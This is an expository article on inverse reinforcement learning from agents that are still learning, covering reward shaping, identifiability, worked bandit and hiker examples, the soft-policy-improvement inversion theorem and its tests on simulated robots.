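# Inferring an agent's reward from how its behavior changes as it learns

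## The problem of inferring a reward from an agent that is still learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Researchers usually assume the agent is an expert, such as a skilled driver. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. An observer records the expert's choices and looks for a reward function under which those choices earn the most over time. Engineers use IRL when they cannot specify a machine's goal by hand. Economists use their own version to estimate what consumers value.

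Often the agent is not an expert. It acts badly at first and improves by trial and error while the observer watches. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) named this version of the problem after the paper's title (LfL for short) and called the improving agent the learner.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who joins a film service without yet knowing what they like, tries a range of genres, and ends up watching mostly thrillers. The user is the learner and the service is the observer. The service has a record of which films the user chose, but not of how much the user enjoyed them. If its designers treat the user as an expert, they will take a western the user hated as evidence that the user likes westerns. Treating the user as a learner lets them infer the opposite, because the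 user tried one western and then watched no more.

### States, policies and learning rules

A *state* s is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, and an *action* a is one of the choices available to the agent in that state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The *reward function* r(s,a) gives the agent's payoff for taking action a in state s. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s.

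Most work in the field also *discounts* later rewards: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times its face value, where γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 today. The agent's aim is then a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)].

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey IRL and its counterpart in economics and find that both use this framework.

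The *Q-function* is the same sum with the starting point fixed. It gives the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following π from then on:

Q(s,a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a].

An agent that knows the Q-function of the best policy can act perfectly by taking the highest-valued action in every state. Real agents are noisier, and the usual model of the noise is the *Boltzmann policy*,

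π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s,a′)),

in which better actions are more likely and worse ones still happen. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random; as β grows it approaches perfect choice. A Boltzmann policy is not in itself a model of learning, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, since an agent could go on making the same graded errors forever. Learning comes in when the agent acts on its own estimates of Q and those estimates move toward the truth.

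A *bandit*, named after the slot machine, is a choice problem with a single state. Each option, or arm, gives a random reward with a fixed mean. A small bandit is enough to show most of the difficulties. Suppose it has three actions, A, B and C, with mean rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. For the film user, these could be thrillers, comedies and westerns. The learner knows none of the means and starts by choosing each action with probability 1/3. Once it has learned them, it follows a Boltzmann policy, choosing A, B and C with probabilities 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 if β = 1, or 0.918, 0.075 and 0.006 if β = 5.

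The *suboptimality gap* Δ of an arm is the difference between the best arm's mean and its own: 0.5 for B and 1 for C. *Regret* is the reward a learner loses by having to learn. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, write it as a sum over arms,

Regret(T) = Σᵢ Δᵢ E[nᵢ(T)],

where nᵢ(T) counts the choices of arm i in the first T rounds. A learner that tries each of the three actions ten times and then stays with A has a regret of 10 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 = 15, however long it goes on. Its average regret per round therefore shrinks to zero, which makes it a *no-regret learner*. One that chooses at random forever loses 0.5 a round on average and never improves on that.

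A *learning rule* is the procedure that turns the present policy and the latest experience into the next policy, and each such change is a *learning step*. Q-learning is a standard example. After taking action a in state s and landing in s′, the agent revises its estimate by

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η[r(s,a) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)],

where η is a small step size. The reward stands inside the bracket, so the size and direction of the change depend on it. An observer who knew the rule and could see the change would have an equation with the reward as the unknown.

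### Why expert behavior leaves the reward undetermined

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the standard problem, in which the observed behavior is already optimal. They identified a problem they called degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions makes the same behavior optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal, because no action is better than any other. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

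A less obvious member of the set comes from *reward shaping*. Take any function f of the state and replace the reward r(s,a) by

r(s,a) + f(s) − γE[f(s′)],

where the expectation runs over the next state. Along any path the added terms are f(s₀) − γf(s₁), then γf(s₁) − γ²f(s₂), and so on. Each negative term cancels against the positive term that follows it, and in the long run only f(s₀) survives. The agent cannot change the state it starts from, so the addition favors no action over another. In terms of the Q-function, every action in state s gains the same amount, f(s).

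Suppose a hiker's only reward is 10 points for reaching a hut, and let f be the distance still to go in kilometers. With γ close to 1, the shaped reward also adds about a point for each kilometer the hiker moves toward the hut and subtracts about a point for each kilometer away from it. A hiker with the original reward wants only to reach the hut, while one with the shaped reward seems to enjoy every step toward it, yet the same route is best for both. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes of this kind that are guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

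The ambiguity is even wider within a single environment. An expert in the three-action example always chooses A. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C fit that behavior, but so do 1, 0.99 and 0, or 1, 0 and 0.5. The observer learns that A is best but not how B compares with C. From the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell chose one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. This heuristic gives a definite answer, but the expert's behavior provides no evidence for that reward over the others that fit.

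A noisy expert leaves less open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied an expert whose settled policy is Boltzmann with a known β, for an agent that also places some value on keeping its choices random. They proved that the rewards consistent with such a policy are exactly

r(s,a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

with v an arbitrary function of the state. So the noise removes everything except the shaping. Their counting argument makes the result plausible. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones, since the probabilities in each state must sum to one, and n numbers stay free.

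With one state, the shaping term reduces to a constant added to all three rewards. An observer who knows that β = 1 can take logarithms of the probabilities 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 and find that the reward for A is 0.5 higher than for B, and the reward for B is 0.5 higher than for C. The observer cannot tell rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 from rewards of 11, 10.5 and 10, but this hardly matters because no choice depends on the added constant. Not knowing β, as is the case with people, is a more serious problem, because an agent with β = 0.1 and rewards of 10, 5 and 0 would produce the same probabilities.

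If all the candidate rewards lead to the same behavior, an observer who only wants to copy the agent in its current environment doesn't need to choose between them. But Cao and colleagues stress that people usually want a reward in order to predict what the agent would do in a different environment, where the candidates can lead to different behavior. Even shaping is no longer harmless there, because the term E[f(s′)] depends on where actions lead. If a landslide closes one of the hiker's paths, a table of shaped rewards computed beforehand still rewards progress along that path.

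Cao and colleagues also found that the reward becomes *identifiable* up to a constant if the observer can watch agents with the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. Enough data of this kind would determine the reward, apart from the constant. Observers can seldom arrange this, but an agent that is still learning offers another kind of variation, since its policy changes while its environment stays the same.

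### Russell's question

When Stuart Russell introduced IRL to artificial intelligence researchers in 1998, he asked whether one could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning", as Guo and colleagues recount. But Ng and Russell's paper two years later assumed that the agent already behaved optimally, and so did most later work.

Researchers took up the question in earnest about twenty years later. In 2019 Kubala, Konidaris and Greenwald published *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Learning Agent*, and Jacq and colleagues published their LfL method, which recovers a reward from two successive policies of a learner when the observer knows its learning rule. Russell returned to the question as one of Abdel Sadek's co-authors.

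*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two reinforcement learners. One receives shaped rewards, while the other receives the plain rewards but starts with its Q-values shifted by the shaping function. Wiewiora proves that the two make identical updates throughout learning and that, for a broad class of policies, their behavior is indistinguishable. An observer who does not know a learner's initial Q-values may therefore be unable to tell whether its reward is shaped, even after watching the whole learning process.

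### What the observer may see

How much an observer can infer also depends on what information it has. The published methods all assume that the learner sees its rewards and the observer does not, but they differ on how much of the learner's policy the observer can see and whether it can see where actions lead.

The most generous assumption is that the observer sees the learner's *policy parameters*, the numbers that determine its policy, after every learning step. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) starts from this assumption. In its simplest case, the observer also knows the learning rates and how a small change in each parameter would alter the situations the learner meets. An engineer with saved copies of a network from each stage of its training has nearly this much information. When the observer must estimate the effects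 of parameter changes from recorded runs, it also sees the state that follows each action.

With *whole policies*, the observer knows the probability of every action in every state before and after a learning step, but not how the agent produces those probabilities. In the three-action example, it might see them change from 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 to 0.506, 0.307, 0.186. The exact result of Jacq and colleagues applies to this case. Their observer needs no record of individual outcomes, but it must know the transition probabilities, so it knows what outcomes to expect.

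An observer can't see a person's policy directly. More realistically, the observer has *batches of trajectories*, one for each successive policy, that record the states the learner passed through and the actions it took. These records also show which state followed each action. The observer first has to estimate each policy from its batch, and any error in the estimate carries over into every later step of the inference. In one set of experiments, Jacq and colleagues supplied 1,000 state-action pairs per policy. In the three-action example, frequencies estimated from 1,000 choices are typically off by one or two percentage points. That error is tolerable when a learning step changes the policy a lot, but it obscures a small change.

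Using batches also requires knowing when one policy ends and the next begins. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) consider a learner whose policy may change after every trajectory. They group neighboring trajectories and treat each group as if it came from a single policy. A larger group provides more data for each estimate but mixes data from different policies.

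The observer with the least information sees *one stream of actions*, such as A, C, B, A, B, A, A, with a slightly different policy behind each choice. Guo and colleagues study this situation for bandits, and the film service is in it too. A bandit has no next state to observe, so the only outcome is the payoff, which is hidden. (Where there are several states, as in part of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' work, the stream includes them.) One choice is far too little to estimate a policy from, so the observer has to rely on assumptions about how the learner learns. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, give their observer somewhat more information, an estimate of the learner's choice probabilities in each round.

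Even then, Petriconi and colleagues argue, the observer can recover only the learner's current belief about the arms, which may be wrong. If the first two thrillers a user watches happen to be poor, the user will turn to comedies for a while. Without the user's ratings, the film service can't directly tell whether the user had bad luck or dislikes thrillers.

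## When a learner reveals more than an expert

In some environments, an expert's behavior carries no information about its reward, but an observer can infer a fair amount about a learner's reward by watching how the learner reacts to what it gets. Often, though, a learner's behavior is less informative than an expert's, because many of the learner's choices come from ignorance or bad luck.

### Measuring how much behavior reveals

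The usual measure is *mutual information*, the average amount by which seeing the behavior reduces the observer's uncertainty about the reward. Let θ be the unknown reward, one of a list of candidates, and D the observed behavior. Then

I(θ; D) = H(θ) − H(θ|D).

Here H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ) is the *entropy* of the observer's beliefs, in bits, and H(θ|D) is the average entropy that remains after the observer updates on the data. With two equally likely candidates for θ, the observer starts with 1 bit of entropy. If the data always leave it 90% sure of one of them, 0.47 bits remain, so the behavior has supplied 0.53 bits. This reduction is an upper limit on what an observer can learn, and an observer reaches it only if it knows exactly how the agent chooses.

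Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used the measure to show that good behavior can be uninformative. Suppose action B pays nothing and action A pays 1, 2, 3 or 4. A perfect agent always takes A, so an observer can't tell from its choices which of the four amounts A pays. A Boltzmann agent takes A more often the more A pays, so the observer can identify the payoff from its choice probabilities. The researchers proved that this can happen with any number of candidate rewards.

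They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four candidate rewards, so identifying the right one took 2 bits of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and its behavior gave less than 0.01 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead drove worse, but its behavior gave about 1 bit because its mistakes depended on its reward. It would leave the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed.

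### The apple and the banana

A learner also makes mistakes that depend on its reward. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, compared learners with experts that follow a fixed Boltzmann policy. These experts already reveal more about their reward than perfect experts do, so they are a harder baseline for learners to beat.

Their simplest example has two actions. Action A yields an apple with probability 1 − ε and a banana with probability ε, and action B reverses these probabilities. The agent prefers one of the fruits, and the observer starts with no idea which. To work through it, suppose the preferred fruit is worth +1 and the other −1, each run ends when the agent gets a fruit, and β = 2.

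An expert knows ε. If it prefers apples, action A is worth (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε on average, and B is worth the negative of that. At ε = 0 the expert takes A with probability 0.98, and two of its choices give the observer 0.96 bits, nearly all the information about which fruit it prefers. The gap between the actions' values narrows as ε grows toward 0.5. At ε = 0.5 each action is equally likely to give either fruit, so both are worth 0 on average, whichever fruit the expert prefers. The expert then chooses at random, and the observer can't learn its preference however many choices it sees.

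Now take a learner that knows none of this. Its Q-estimates for both actions start at 0, and after each fruit it moves the estimate for the action it took halfway to the reward it received. Its first choice is random and gives 0 bits. Suppose it takes A and gets an apple. If it likes apples, its estimate for A rises to 0.5 while B stays at 0, and it repeats A with probability

exp(2 × 0.5) / (exp(2 × 0.5) + exp(0)) = 0.73.

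If the learner prefers bananas, its estimate for A falls to −0.5 and it repeats A with probability 0.27. So the observer's confidence that the learner prefers apples rises from 0.5 to 0.73 after a repeat and falls to 0.27 after a switch. Either way, the observer's uncertainty drops from 1 bit to 0.84 bits, so one reaction supplies about 0.16 bits of information. If A had yielded a banana, the two probabilities would be swapped and the observer would gain the same amount of information.

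The calculation does not use ε. As Giles and Chan point out, the learner is equally informative at every level of noise, whereas the expert becomes less informative as noise increases. With the numbers above, two choices by either agent carry the same information at ε ≈ 0.41. Between 0.41 and 0.5, the observer learns more by watching the learner.

All of this requires the observer to see the fruit. The learner's reaction is evidence of whether it liked what it got, so the observer has to know what that was to infer a taste for apples. At ε = 0.5, an apple lover repeats its action with probability 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.5, and so does a banana lover, so the actions alone can't distinguish them. At ε = 0.2, the actions alone give some information because A usually yields an apple, but only 0.06 bits, compared with 0.16 when the observer also sees the fruit.

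A learner's choices can reveal a lot even in a bandit problem, where the only outcome is a reward the observer can't see. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) considers a learner that follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating an arm after a reward of 1 and switching at random after a 0. An observer who knows the rule can infer each reward from the next choice. The strategy is poor, since it abandons the best arm whenever that arm gives a 0. But a helper that sees the learner's choices, and decides which arm to pull in its place, can in principle do as well as if it saw the rewards. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, the assisted learner had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy tested.

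In the same simulations, an expert revealed more than the learners did over the first five choices. The researchers showed an observer five choices by each kind of agent, then measured the log-density it assigned to the arms' true payoff probabilities, where 0 means it had learned nothing. This was 1.55 for a noisy expert and at most 0.95 for the five learners. A learner can hardly reveal more than an expert this early if the observer sees no outcomes, because the learner has had little chance to find out which arms are good.

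### Simulations with more states

To go beyond the fruit example, Giles and Chan built an observer that simulates one copy of the learner for each candidate reward. All the copies start with the same Q-estimates. For each trajectory, the observer calculates how likely each copy was to take the recorded actions, and raises or lowers the probability of each candidate accordingly. It then computes the rewards each candidate would have given along that trajectory and updates the matching copy with them. The copy with the true reward continues to match the real learner, while the others tend to diverge from it. The observer needs the learning rule, β, the starting estimates and the states the learner passed through.

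The two learners updated their estimates toward different targets. One used a form of Q-learning, whose target is the immediate reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. The other used direct evaluation, whose target is the discounted sum of the rewards it collected from that point to the end of the trajectory. Both started with estimates of 0, chose actions with a Boltzmann policy and learned after each trajectory. On the Nth visit to a state and action, they moved the estimate a fraction 1/(N + 1) of the way to its target, so half the way on the first visit, then a third, then a quarter.

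Giles and Chan designed the first environment, which had four states and three actions, so that an observer could not identify the reward by watching an expert. They took an arbitrary reward and shaped it in three ways, giving four candidates that all produce the same policy in a Boltzmann expert. An observer watching the expert therefore kept its initial probability of 25% for each candidate. When the observer watched a direct-evaluation learner with β = 5, its probability for the true reward approached 1 over 500 trajectories.

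The second was a 5×5 gridworld with a hole and two reward squares. Each reward square was worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, giving 25 candidate pairs of values and 4.6 bits of initial uncertainty. When the agent tried to move, it sometimes slipped sideways, with probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 in the main comparison. Over 150 runs, the Q-learner could be more informative than the expert at β = 2, but the expert was more informative at β = 10. An expert with a higher β makes fewer random errors, so each of its moves is stronger evidence about the squares' values.

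More slipping made the expert less informative, as in the fruit example, but had little effect on how informative the direct-evaluation learner was. The Q-learner seemed to become *more* informative. Giles and Chan suspect that slipping slows its learning, so its behavior keeps changing for longer. The direct-evaluation learner revealed the most per trajectory near the beginning. At that stage it has had only a few experiences, so the observer can tell which one changed its behavior.

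The third set of environments was random, with three to six states, two actions and 16 candidate rewards. A single trajectory from a learner carried less information than one from an expert. Over a whole run of 200 trajectories, however, the Q-learner revealed more in every setting tested, and it usually overtook the expert within the first 30. An expert gives the observer repeated samples of one policy, and after a while further samples add little. A learner responds to one experience after another, including experiences on paths that an expert would avoid. A higher β increased the information in each trajectory but generally reduced the total, because an agent that sticks closely to the best route reveals little about the others.

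These simulations were small, and the observer had the right model of the agent. When Giles and Chan had the observer treat learners as experts, or experts as learners, it did barely better than its initial guess.

### How the learner gave away its shaping

The result with four shaped rewards looks paradoxical. Shaping changes neither the best policy nor the Boltzmann expert's policy, yet an observer watching the learner identified the true reward almost with certainty.

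The explanation is that shaping affects behavior while the agent is still learning. In the bandit with actions A, B and C, shaping can turn the rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 into 11, 10.5 and 10, which makes no difference to an expert. Suppose instead that the agent is a learner with β = 1, that its estimates start at 0 and move halfway to the first reward, and that rewards have no noise. By chance it tries C first. If C's reward is 0, the three estimates remain equal and the next choice is still random. If C's reward is 10, the estimate for C rises to 5 while the others stay at 0, and the learner chooses C again with probability 0.987. It may keep choosing its worst action for thousands of rounds, because its estimates for A and B stay at 0 until it tries them.

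An observer who knows that both learners started at 0 could hardly confuse them. But a third learner might have the plain rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and starting estimates of −10. It tries C, receives 0, and raises its estimate for C to −5 while A and B stay at −10. The gap is again 5, so it also repeats C with probability 0.987, in this case because C turned out better than it had estimated.

Wiewiora's equivalence guarantees such a match for Q-learning, and the proof is short. Let the first learner receive shaped rewards and have estimates Q₁. Let the second receive plain rewards and start with Q₂(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) − f(s). Suppose both take action a in state s and arrive in s′. The first learner changes its estimate by the step size η times

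r + f(s) − γf(s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q₁(s′,a′) − Q₁(s,a).

Now replace Q₁ by Q₂ + f. The maximum in state s′ becomes maxₐ′ Q₂(s′,a′) + f(s′), and its extra γf(s′) cancels the −γf(s′) from the shaping. The last term becomes −Q₂(s,a) − f(s), which cancels the +f(s). What remains is

r + γ maxₐ′ Q₂(s′,a′) − Q₂(s,a),

and this is exactly what the second learner multiplies by η. Both estimates change by the same amount, so the difference between the tables is still f(s) after the step, and by induction after every later step. Within any one state that difference is the same for all actions. A Boltzmann policy depends only on how the actions in a state compare, so the two learners choose with identical probabilities from beginning to end. The same goes for a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate, and for one that does so except for occasional random choices.

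The argument also applies to Giles and Chan's Q-learner, which averages over its possible next actions instead of taking the maximum as the formula does. It almost applies to the direct-evaluation learner. When that learner adds up shaped rewards along a trajectory, the shaping terms cancel except for f at the state where it started counting and a discounted f at the state where it stopped. If the trajectory ends in a final state where f is 0, the match is exact. If the experimenter cuts the trajectory off somewhere else, the discounted term remains and can provide a little evidence about the shaping.

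Apart from that remainder, the observer identified the right shaped reward only because it knew that the estimates started at 0. If it had considered the shifted starting points just as likely, each of the four rewards could have explained the behavior equally well, and the observer would have stayed at 25% on each. Similarly, an observer can't tell whether the hiker enjoys every kilometer of progress or set out believing that places near the hut are better and wants only to reach it.

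The apple and banana result is more robust. A single reaction depends on the agent's initial estimates. An agent with pessimistic initial estimates of −3 will repeat an action with probability 0.88 after getting the fruit it dislikes, because even that fruit was better than it expected, and with probability 0.98 after getting the fruit it likes. But whatever its initial estimates, an agent that prefers apples is more likely to repeat an action if it got an apple than if it got a banana. An observer who sees both reactions often enough can therefore identify the preferred fruit without knowing the initial estimates. Shaping can't hide the preference either, because each run ends with the fruit, where f is 0.

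### Where real learners start

Engineers who watch their own program learn can look up its initial estimates, which strongly affect learning even when the shaping function is ideal. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 25×25 gridworld with an ideal shaping function, the true value of each state. Learners whose estimates started at −1 or 1 had still not converged after 100,000 training steps, but starting the estimates at 0.01 solved the problem.

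With people, researchers have to estimate the starting point from behavior. In *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, Ni, Sun and Li (2023) asked people to choose repeatedly between two options with probabilistic payoffs. Of the Q-learning models they fitted to the choices, those with an individual starting value for each person did best. The average starting value was 0.17 when the payoff was 0 or 1, and −0.82 when people could only lose, with outcomes of −1 or 0. In a second experiment, where the payoff probabilities drifted over time, the averages were 0.01 for gains and −0.71 for losses. Assuming a starting value of 0 in that experiment would have been about right for gains but far too high for losses.

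Other data support less pessimistic starting values. The task in *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* mixed options that could win with options that could lose. Starting values of 0.5 for the first kind and −0.5 for the second fitted people's choices better than 0 did. Letting the starting value vary freely did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameter. So an observer can't safely assume a single starting value for everyone.

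In both studies the researchers could estimate where people started because they had set the payoffs themselves. An observer trying to infer the reward does not know the payoffs.

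## Recovering a reward from a step of soft policy improvement

If a learner works out the exact value of every action before it changes its policy, its next policy depends only on its current policy, its reward and the environment, not on its starting estimates. The LfL method of Jacq and colleagues assumes such a learner.

### Soft policy improvement

The simplest way to improve a policy π₁ is to compute its Q-function and switch, in every state, to the action with the highest value. But a learner that does this stops exploring, and an observer finds out only which action had the highest value in each state.

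*Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning* avoids this by paying the agent to keep its choices random. The measure of randomness is the entropy of the policy, which has the same form as the entropy of an observer's beliefs but uses natural logarithms:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s).

The agent maximizes

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ,aₜ) + αH(π(·|sₜ)))],

where α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth.

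The *soft Q-function* of π₁ adds up the reward for the present action and all later rewards and entropy bonuses under π₁. It satisfies

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Q(s′,a′) − α ln π₁(a′|s′)],

where π₁ picks the action a′ in the next state. The last term is the entropy bonus, since −ln π₁ averages to H.

In a *soft policy improvement*, the learner computes this Q-function and adopts the policy

π₂(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s),

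where Z(s) is the sum that makes the probabilities in state s add up to one. This is a Boltzmann policy with β = 1/α, except that the values in it are those of the old policy π₁. The learner then computes the Q-function of π₂, moves to π₃, and so on.

### Inverting the step

The derivation takes three steps. Taking logarithms of the last equation gives

α ln π₂(a|s) = Q(s,a) − α ln Z(s).

An observer who knows α and π₂ can compute the left side. The right side is the unknown Q-function plus f(s) = −α ln Z(s), which is the same for every action in the state.

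Adding f(s) to every Q-value in state s has the same effect as shaping the reward with f. So α ln π₂ is the soft Q-function of π₁ for the shaped reward

r̄(s,a) = r(s,a) + f(s) − γE[f(s′)].

It must therefore satisfy the equation for soft Q-functions, with r̄ in place of r:

α ln π₂(a|s) = r̄(s,a) + γE[α ln π₂(a′|s′) − α ln π₁(a′|s′)].

The only unknown left is r̄. Since a′ comes from π₁, the expectation is −α times the average of a standard measure of how much two policies differ, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

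KL(π₁‖π₂) = Σₐ π₁(a) ln(π₁(a)/π₂(a)).

It is 0 when the policies are the same and positive otherwise. Rearranging gives the theorem of Jacq and colleagues:

r̄(s,a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγE[KL(π₁(·|s′)‖π₂(·|s′))].

The divergence corrects for the learner's assumption, when it chose π₂, that it would keep following π₁ afterwards. If the learner has stopped changing, the divergence is 0 and only α ln π₂ remains, which is one of the rewards that Cao and colleagues' formula gives for a Boltzmann expert whose policy is fixed.

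To use the formula, the observer must know both policies, the transition probabilities, γ and α. A wrong value of α only rescales the recovered reward, because α multiplies both terms. An error in γ or the transition probabilities distorts the second term by different amounts for actions that lead to different states.

The learner doesn't have to get better at its task for the formula to work. *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extends the theorem to several agents that learn at the same time, such as cars from different makers sharing a road. Each agent makes a soft policy improvement against the others' current policies, but the others change too, so the step may leave it worse off. An observer can still recover each agent's reward, averaged over what the others do and up to shaping, because the derivation uses only the update rule. In the paper's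 simulations, the recovered rewards correlated highly with the true ones.

Watching more steps does not remove the shaping. Jacq and colleagues proved that two learners whose rewards differ only by shaping make the same soft improvement from any policy, so if they start with the same policy, they behave identically from then on. An observer can therefore learn as much about the reward from one exact step as from all of the learner's policies. Extra knowledge about the reward can narrow it down further. If the observer knows that the true reward depends only on the state, it can look for a state-only reward that differs from r̄ by shaping. In a deterministic environment, this recovers the true reward up to a constant.

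### Two small examples

In the bandit with mean rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C, suppose a learner with α = 0.5 starts by choosing uniformly. Each run has only one choice, so the Q-values equal the mean rewards. After one improvement step, the learner's probabilities are proportional to exp(2), exp(1) and exp(0), which gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Multiplying their logarithms by 0.5 gives recovered rewards of −0.204, −0.704 and −1.204. The gaps of 0.5 between them are correct, but each recovered reward is too low by 1.204.

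This calculation did not use the old policy, which matters only when actions have later consequences. In a bandit they have none, so one step of soft policy improvement takes the learner straight to its final policy, and the observer learns no more than it could from a Boltzmann expert.

Suppose a hiker with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5 can stop at a shelter, which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the walk, or go on to a fork for no immediate reward. At the fork, one path leads to a hut and a reward of 1, and the other leads to a dead end and a reward of 0. The hiker initially chooses at random in both places.

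At the fork, the soft Q-values are 1 and 0, so the new policy takes the path to the hut with probability 0.881. At the shelter, stopping is worth 0.5 and going on is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.693) = 0.762, so the new policy goes on with probability 0.628. The first 0.5 in the brackets is the average reward of a random choice at the fork, and 0.693 is the entropy of that choice.

The observer starts from α ln π₂, which is −0.233 for going on and −0.494 for stopping. The divergence between the old and new policies at the fork is 0.434, so the formula adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.434 = 0.195 to going on, for a recovered reward of −0.037. It adds nothing to stopping, after which there are no more choices. The recovered rewards at the fork are −0.063 for the hut and −1.063 for the dead end. The discounted total for each route is then:

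| Route | True total | Recovered total | Total without the KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the shelter | 0.5 | −0.494 | −0.494 |
| Go on, then to the hut | 0.9 | −0.094 | −0.290 |
| Go on, then the dead end | 0 | −0.994 | −1.190 |

Each recovered total is 0.994 below the true one, so the differences between routes are exactly right. Individual rewards can still look wrong. Going on seems to have a higher reward than stopping, because the shaping has moved part of the hut's reward to an earlier decision. Without the KL term, even the differences between totals are wrong, and the hut route appears to beat the shelter by 0.2 instead of 0.4.

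### Working from trajectories

When the observer estimates the policies from samples, the logarithm in the formula magnifies errors in small probabilities. In the bandit, an estimate of C's probability from 1,000 choices is off by about 0.009, a tenth of the true value, so the recovered reward is off by about 0.05. An action with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 choices. If it never appears, its estimated reward is minus infinity.

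The algorithm of Jacq and colleagues for trajectories has four stages:

1. It fits a policy to each batch of trajectories by maximum likelihood. A small entropy bonus, unrelated to α, keeps the fitted policies from ruling out actions.
2. For each pair of successive policies, it fits a separate function of the state to the log-ratios ln(πₖ/πₖ₊₁) of the observed actions. The average of these log-ratios in a state is the KL divergence. The researchers found that a separate function gave less noisy results than computing the divergence from the fitted policies.
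3. It sets the reward to the logarithm of a policy that imitates the last batch. If the learner had finished learning by then, the theorem would give this reward, up to a factor of α.
4. It adjusts this reward to fit all the steps at once. Each step k gives its own estimate r̄ₖ with its own shaping, so the algorithm looks for a single reward r and a separate function fₖ for each step such that r̄ₖ(s,a) ≈ r(s,a) + fₖ(s) − γfₖ(s′).

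In a small environment with a table of rewards, the third stage is unnecessary. With neural networks, the researchers found that going straight to the fourth stage produced rewards that fitted the observed states but did not generalize to others.

### Tests on a gridworld and on simulated robots

Jacq and colleagues first checked the theorem with exact policies in a small deterministic gridworld (γ = 0.96, α = 0.3). The learner's uniform starting policy scored −19.7, including entropy bonuses, and one soft improvement raised this to 0.72. From these two policies alone, the observer recovered a reward whose best policy scored 5.68, the highest score possible. When the observer searched for a state-only reward, it found the true one up to a small constant.

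Estimating each policy from 1,000 state-action pairs lowered the observer's average to 4.68 after three observed improvements, still above the 4.18 of the learner's best policy. The observer had also assumed α = 0.7 instead of 0.3. It also did about as well as or better than learners that followed other rules.

The researchers then tested the method on four simulated robots: Reacher, an arm that reaches for a target; HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; Ant, which has four legs; and Hopper, which has one. The learner used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that does not make soft policy improvements. The observer saw 2,048 state-action pairs from each of the learner's policies. It then used PPO to train on the reward it had recovered, and the researchers scored its performance on the true reward. They scaled the scores so that 0 matches the learner's first policy and 1 matches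 the last policy the observer saw.

| Robot | Observer's final score |
|---|---|
| Reacher | 1.54 ± 0.11 |
| Ant | 1.53 ± 0.60 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.40 ± 0.25 |
| Hopper | −0.99 ± 0.78 |

The observer did better than the learner on three robots, but on Hopper it ended up worse than a learner that had barely started. Jacq and colleagues suggest that this is because Hopper often falls early in training and stays down, so the observer may take the fallen state to be rewarding. They did not test this explanation.

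Leftover shaping could produce a similar effect. Shaping with a constant function adds a fixed amount to the reward at every step. This makes no difference if the task never ends, but if a fall ends the run, a fixed penalty per step gives the agent a reason to fall early.

In the published runs of the method, the observer began training by copying the learner's last recorded behavior. Ramponi and colleagues reran it with an observer that started from the learner's initial policy, and the method failed on Hopper again.

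It is less clear how much of the success comes from inverting the learning steps, because both the initial reward and the observer's starting policy come from imitation. In the robot experiments, the algorithm used 3,000 optimization steps for the imitation reward and 1,000 to fit it to the learner's improvements. Jacq and colleagues did not report scores for an observer that skipped the fitting stage.

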